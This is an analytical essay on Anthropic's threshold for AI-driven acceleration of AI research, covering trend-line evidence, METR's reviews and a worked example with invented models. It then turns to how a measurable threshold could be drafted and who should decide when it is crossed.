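Mythos Preview may have scored so well mainly because it was larger. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi argues that Opus 4.7's return to the old trend line supports this explanation. On that view, Anthropic's trend compares Opus models before the jump with a larger class of model after it, and the 5.8 points measure the effect of the extra size.

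This explanation fits the flat gap since April, because a move to a larger size happens once. But size alone can't explain the score of Opus 5, which belongs to the smaller class and scored as high as Mythos 5. Anthropic might have found a way to pass on some of the larger models' abilities to smaller ones, or its methods might have improved faster than the old trend.

It also differs from Anthropic's explanation, which credits specific research advances. Both could be partly true. The difference hardly matters for the threshold, because acceleration that comes from a larger model or a human discovery is not caused by AI.

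The jump may also be partly an effect of Anthropic's internal benchmarks. A company works hardest on the skills it measures, so its own tests may show larger gains than outside tests do. The writer Ramez Naam used Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale and got a less impressive result. At least one older score in his chart does not match Epoch's, so his conversion is only a rough check. METR's October analysis also supports this explanation, with a ratio of 1.4 when it included models from all developers.

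However, public benchmarks may be too easy to measure the full jump seen internally, so a smaller jump on them would not necessarily mean that the internal one was false. On Epoch's cybersecurity index, which includes harder tests, Mythos Preview's lead was about seven months, similar to the five months on Anthropic's index.

Anthropic's other automated tests can't establish whether the trend has bent. In one, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model. In June Anthropic discovered that the results had depended on which type of processor each run used. When it repeated the test on fixed hardware, Mythos Preview's average speedup rose from 42-fold to 61-fold. Mythos 5 reached 70-fold, a moderate improvement consistent with its AECI score. But the correction was large enough to show that a change in hardware could easily be mistaken for a change in the trend.

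### What outside reviewers examined

METR reviewed Anthropic's findings several times, with different amounts of information. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers the February Risk Report and notes that the finding for Opus 4.6 depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The earlier automated tests had become too easy for their results to rule anything out.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not put an upper limit on its abilities. METR judged the results consistent with roughly on-trend improvement, and a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic supported this. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

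METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 was more mixed. The model did much better than Opus 5 in a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. METR considered this consistent with an above-trend gain in some research skills, but thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. The model was still below expert level on tasks that required more judgment. METR suspected that this judgment matters more in real research than in most tests, because researchers often work with scarce and expensive feedback.

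These reviews do not independently test the threshold. METR stated for both Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 that it was not verifying compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. For Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked two questions that correspond closely to the policy's words "observe or expect": whether AI had already dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during the model's development, and whether using the model would do so now. METR wrote the summary under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the text, and METR then approved the final version.

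### Why the finding changed while the line stayed straight

From April to September, Anthropic repeatedly found that it had not crossed the threshold, but its wording became less confident. It described the acceleration from AI as "well short" of a sustained doubling in the Mythos 5 card, but dropped "well" in the Opus 5 card in July. Its confidence was lower in August partly because of early signs of a possible acceleration.

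The September card for Opus 5.5 again reported no sustained doubling caused by AI. Anthropic rated the model's research abilities as equal to or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1. In November, Anthropic announced that it had passed the threshold as a company, though it still did not consider its newest model, Mythos 5.2, to have passed it.

The published AECI results up to Mythos 5.1 show no acceleration after Mythos Preview, so they do not explain this change. Anthropic's explanation would have to come from its other measures, many of which are confidential. Anthropic warns that these indicators lag, so it would have trouble detecting a very recent acceleration.

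A straight trend line is also weaker evidence than Anthropic first suggested. In April, Anthropic argued that if overall progress has not accelerated, we can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating it. That holds only if progress would have continued at the same pace without AI. By August, Anthropic believed that its use of recent models was a key factor in *maintaining* the current rate, which implies that progress would have slowed without them. The slope-ratio test can detect a doubling relative to the past, which is the threshold in the July wording, but it cannot measure how much of a steady trend depends on AI.

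## Writing a threshold that two readers would apply alike

Analysts have estimated Anthropic's progress in 2026 at 1.1 to 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on the breakpoint, benchmarks and models they chose. Much of that spread comes from choices a developer could make before anyone sees the data. If the developer writes those choices down, two people who apply the threshold should get the same answer, though the threshold may still not be sensible.

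### The drafting steps

A draft threshold should first name the data series and its version. Anthropic refits its index for each system card, and Claude Mythos 5's score fell by 1.8 points between two cards. If two models came out two months apart, an error of that size would change the apparent pace by about 11 points per year. The developer can keep new results from altering an old model's score by holding each benchmark's difficulty and slope fixed. When the benchmarks become too easy, the developer should recalculate both the reference rate and the current rate on a new version of the index.

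The next step is to write down the reference rate as a number, with its error and the years and method behind it. Suppose a developer's models gained 15 points per year in the reference period, with a 90% interval of 13 to 17. If the rule is just "double the past rate", one reader can defend a threshold of 26 and another a threshold of 34. Writing "30 points per year" gives both readers the same threshold. It also stops anyone from choosing a breakpoint after seeing the data, a choice that alone moved Anthropic's slope ratio from 1.86 to 4.3. The error is still worth publishing because it shows readers how little weight to give a near miss.

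The draft must then state whose models count, and the answer has to be the same for both rates. From spring 2024 to late 2025, the best models from any company gained about 15.5 points per year, and Anthropic's own gained about 13.5. Doubling these rates gives thresholds of 31 and 27 points per year, so a company improving at 28 would cross only the lower one. The draft should also specify whether a company or a single model crosses the threshold. Zinner noted that in November 2026 Anthropic reached different conclusions about its models and about the company within a day.

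Each model also needs a date. The date of internal completion is better than the date of public release, because a model can speed up research before it is released, or without ever being released. The developer has to define which internal models belong in the series, or it could leave out the one that matters most. Anthropic has a partial definition for its Risk Reports, which must cover at least any internal model it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Outsiders cannot see completion dates, so someone with access has to confirm them.

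The next items to specify are the required multiple and the minimum duration, which OpenAI leaves at "several months". The duration depends on how noisy the scores are. The next table assumes a new model every two months, an error of plus or minus 3 points on each score (a 90% interval), and a threshold of 30. It counts the threshold as crossed if the upper end of the interval for the current rate reaches 30. A false alarm is a crossing declared when the true rate is still 15.

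| Models | Time covered | Error in the yearly rate | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | ±12.7 | 38% |
| 4 | 6 months | ±8.0 | 8% |
| 6 | 10 months | ±4.3 | Almost none |

Four months is clearly too short. Six months looks like a reasonable minimum, although a developer moving at double speed would make a year of ordinary progress in that time.

The draft also has to say whether the threshold counts as crossed when the interval includes it. Suppose the true rate is exactly 30 and the developer has six models. A rule based on the best estimate would miss the crossing half the time. Requiring the whole interval to be above 30 would miss it 95% of the time, while requiring only the upper end to be above 30 would miss it 5% of the time. This last rule is the most cautious, but it gives a developer at 1.5 times the reference rate about an 11% chance of a false alarm at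 any one reading. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI favors caution. Its signatories must set measurable thresholds and apply safety margins for uncertainty, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), a comparison of company frameworks by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

The threshold also needs a rule for uncertainty about causes, because an index can't show how much of an acceleration is due to AI. One option is to presume that AI caused the acceleration unless the developer can show otherwise. Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense because the developer holds most of the evidence.

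Finally, the draft should say who decides whether the threshold has been crossed, and when. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models were already past the threshold on July 15. If so, nearly four months passed before the company announced the crossing, and at double speed that is enough time for almost eight months of ordinary progress. Fixed dates for checking the threshold would limit such delays.

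### A specimen, applied to six invented models

A threshold that follows these steps might read:

> A developer crosses this threshold when its best models improve at 30 points per year or more on version 1 of the index. An outside evaluator measures this rate on the first day of each quarter and publishes the result within 30 days. The evaluator fits a straight line to the scores of all models, released or not, that set a company record in the previous twelve months, dating each model from the end of its training. The line must cover at least four models and six months. The developer has crossed the threshold if the upper end of the slope's 90% interval reaches 30, unless it shows the evaluator that causes other than AI account for most of the increase over the reference rate of 15 points per year.

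Now suppose the evaluator takes a reading in month 12 and finds these six models:

| Model | Training ended | Public release | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 1 | 160 |
| B | Month 2 | Month 3 | 166 |
| C | Month 4 | Month 6 | 169 |
| D | Month 6 | Month 9 | 175 |
| E | Month 8 | Month 11 | 178 |
| F | Month 10 | None | 184 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is

slope = Σ(*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ(*t* − *t̄*)²

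where *t* is a model's date in months, *y* is its score, and the bars mark averages. With completion dates, this is 162 / 70, or 2.31 points per month, which is 27.8 per year. If each score has an error of plus or minus 3 points, independent of the others, the error in the slope is 3 / √70 per month, or 4.3 per year. The interval is therefore 23.5 to 32.1.

| Rule | Figure compared with 30 | Crossed? |
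|---|---|---|
| Completion dates, no error margin | 27.8 | No |
| Completion dates, with error margin | 32.1 | Yes |
| Release dates, with error margin | 25.0 | No |

The first two rows use the same models, scores and dates, and differ only in whether the rule includes a margin for error. The specimen includes one, so this developer has crossed the threshold unless it can show that AI was not the main cause.

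In the last row, where models are dated by release, the developer improves at only 20.6 points per year, and the upper end of the interval is 25.0. Most of the difference comes from the growing delay between training and release, since leaving out model F but keeping completion dates would lower the slope only to 27.0. A company that tested its models for longer before release would appear to slow down, even if its research continued at the same pace.

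The specimen's figure of 4.3 may be too large, because errors that affect all the scores equally cancel out of the slope. But if the index exaggerates gains at the top of its scale, no margin of this kind will correct for that. The evaluator also still has to judge the developer's argument about causes, so two evaluators could agree on every number and reach different verdicts.

### Thresholds that need no past rate

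A developer can avoid reference rates by setting an absolute limit. Critics of OpenAI's one-fifth rule proposed halting when a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, passes two months. They chose two months as roughly the time a good researcher needs, without AI, to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, would accept.

An absolute limit needs no past period, breakpoint or counterfactual rate, and is harder to reinterpret later. But even "two months" could mean about 350 hours, counting 40-hour weeks, or about 1,460, counting every hour. At the critics' assumed doubling time of 3.5 months, time horizons would grow from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to the first limit in about 17 months and to the second in about 24. The critics expected roughly two years, which fits the second reading better, although working time is the more natural reading for METR's tasks.

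Measurement is a bigger obstacle, because even the lower limit is more than ten times as long as any task in METR's March 2026 suite. The limit also doesn't account for speed. A developer could reach it after years of steady progress that gave safety researchers time to prepare. If horizons instead began to double every month, a model would go from 12 hours to 350 in about five months, and the rule would give no warning before the model reached the limit.

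Anthropic's threshold can also be met by full substitution for research staff, which is closer to the danger itself and requires no index. But no company will stop using its researchers just to test whether its models can replace them, so in practice the evidence comes from tests and staff surveys. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how weak a survey can be. When employees were asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, the lowest probability they could choose was "<50%". Five of the 16 initially gave other answers, and Anthropic followed up with those five. METR thought this could bias the results toward lower risk, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

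Substitution is also a late signal of acceleration. METR notes that AI could carry out all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction. Progress might then be extremely fast even though the models had not replaced the staff. Anthropic's cost condition could delay the threshold further, since a model that did all the work at six times the cost of people would not count.

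An earlier threshold with lighter duties makes mistakes less harmful. In the invented example, a developer might have to publish its series and invite outside review at 1.5 times the reference rate, or 22.5 points per year. The six models would cross that threshold with or without the error margin, because the low end of their interval is 23.5. With the margin, they would also cross it when measured by release dates. The drawback is more false alarms, which might lead people to stop taking the alarms seriously. At the ordinary rate of 15 points per year, about 11% of readings based on six evenly spaced models would cross this lower threshold by chance.

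Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's previous policy had two levels for AI research. The first was full automation of an entry-level, remote-only researcher's work, and the second was dramatic acceleration. Anthropic promised to make an affirmative case at the first level that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. In February 2026 it replaced both levels with the doubling threshold and dropped that promise.

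### Fixed numbers or argued judgment

Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, want numerical thresholds set in advance. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria. Eight scored 10% or less for quantitative risk thresholds. Most used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much uplift is meaningful. The researchers worry that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept a vague commitment, or predict what the company will do.

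Numbers also make it obvious when a company changes its thresholds. Google DeepMind's previous framework gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration. The current one refers only to "historical rates". xAI, which makes the Grok models, published a draft framework with specific capability thresholds but removed them from the final version in August 2025. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cybersecurity tests. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that such changes can reflect learning, but without published reasons outsiders can't tell whether a company has learned something or weakened its commitment.

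In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* similarly advised Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Anthropic thinks nobody knows enough yet to specify these tests far in advance. It stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because, it said, they could miss new risks or be too conservative, and its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve beforehand. Anthropic now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, which outside reviewers can criticize. It has found the acceleration threshold itself "difficult to operationalize" and concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment.

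Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old version had perverse effects that could have grown as AI improved. He prefers to treat such policies as works in progress. According to Williams and Freund, one perverse effect was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a threshold had been crossed, because a crossing could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause.

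That incentive is a problem, but it supports fixed numbers at least as much as it counts against them. A company that wants to avoid an unwelcome finding can do so more easily when the test depends on judgment. Anthropic declared a crossing under its more flexible policy, but that policy imposes few firm duties, so the declaration is little evidence of what a company would do if declaring a crossing meant it had to pause.

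Critics may expect too much from numbers, which are only as clear as the unit and method behind them. Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for quantifying its one-fifth rule, but the rule can require a new generation every three days or every six weeks, depending on which dates readers choose. Anthropic's 1,000-fold figure was also precise, but it rested partly on an informal guess about post-training.

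The two sides disagree less if a fixed rate only determines when an outside review begins, and reviewers then judge the cause and the safeguards. This wouldn't satisfy anyone who wants an automatic halt, but the measurements depend too heavily on dates and error margins to be a good basis for one.

### Who should make the determination

Anthropic has to seek outside review only after it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, so the company makes the main judgment itself. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, has partly remedied this because it can also request a review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

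The rules for the reviews are stronger. A reviewing organization cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receives the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and has 30 days to comment. It must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish whatever it likes, including criticism. None of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, including an earlier version of Anthropic's, promised outside evaluators that kind of freedom to publish.

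Practice has moved in the same direction. When METR reviewed the February Risk Report, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not. For the August report, METR describes only a right to redact non-public information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used that right and whether METR's own findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

Some proposals would take the decision away from the company. The critics who suggested the two-month limit want independent evaluators to determine whether OpenAI has crossed its thresholds, because OpenAI has a large commercial interest in continuing development. Anthropic thinks that in the long term, third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. It suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this voluntarily in the meantime.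 Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also proposes giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

An independent evaluator would not lose money by finding that a threshold had been crossed, provided that the developer neither pays it nor controls its access. But ambiguous data would still be ambiguous. METR had extensive access and still found much of Anthropic's evidence ambiguous.

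Legal enforcement would make precise wording more important. California can already fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Google DeepMind's threshold would be very hard to enforce in court because it specifies neither the rate nor the years.
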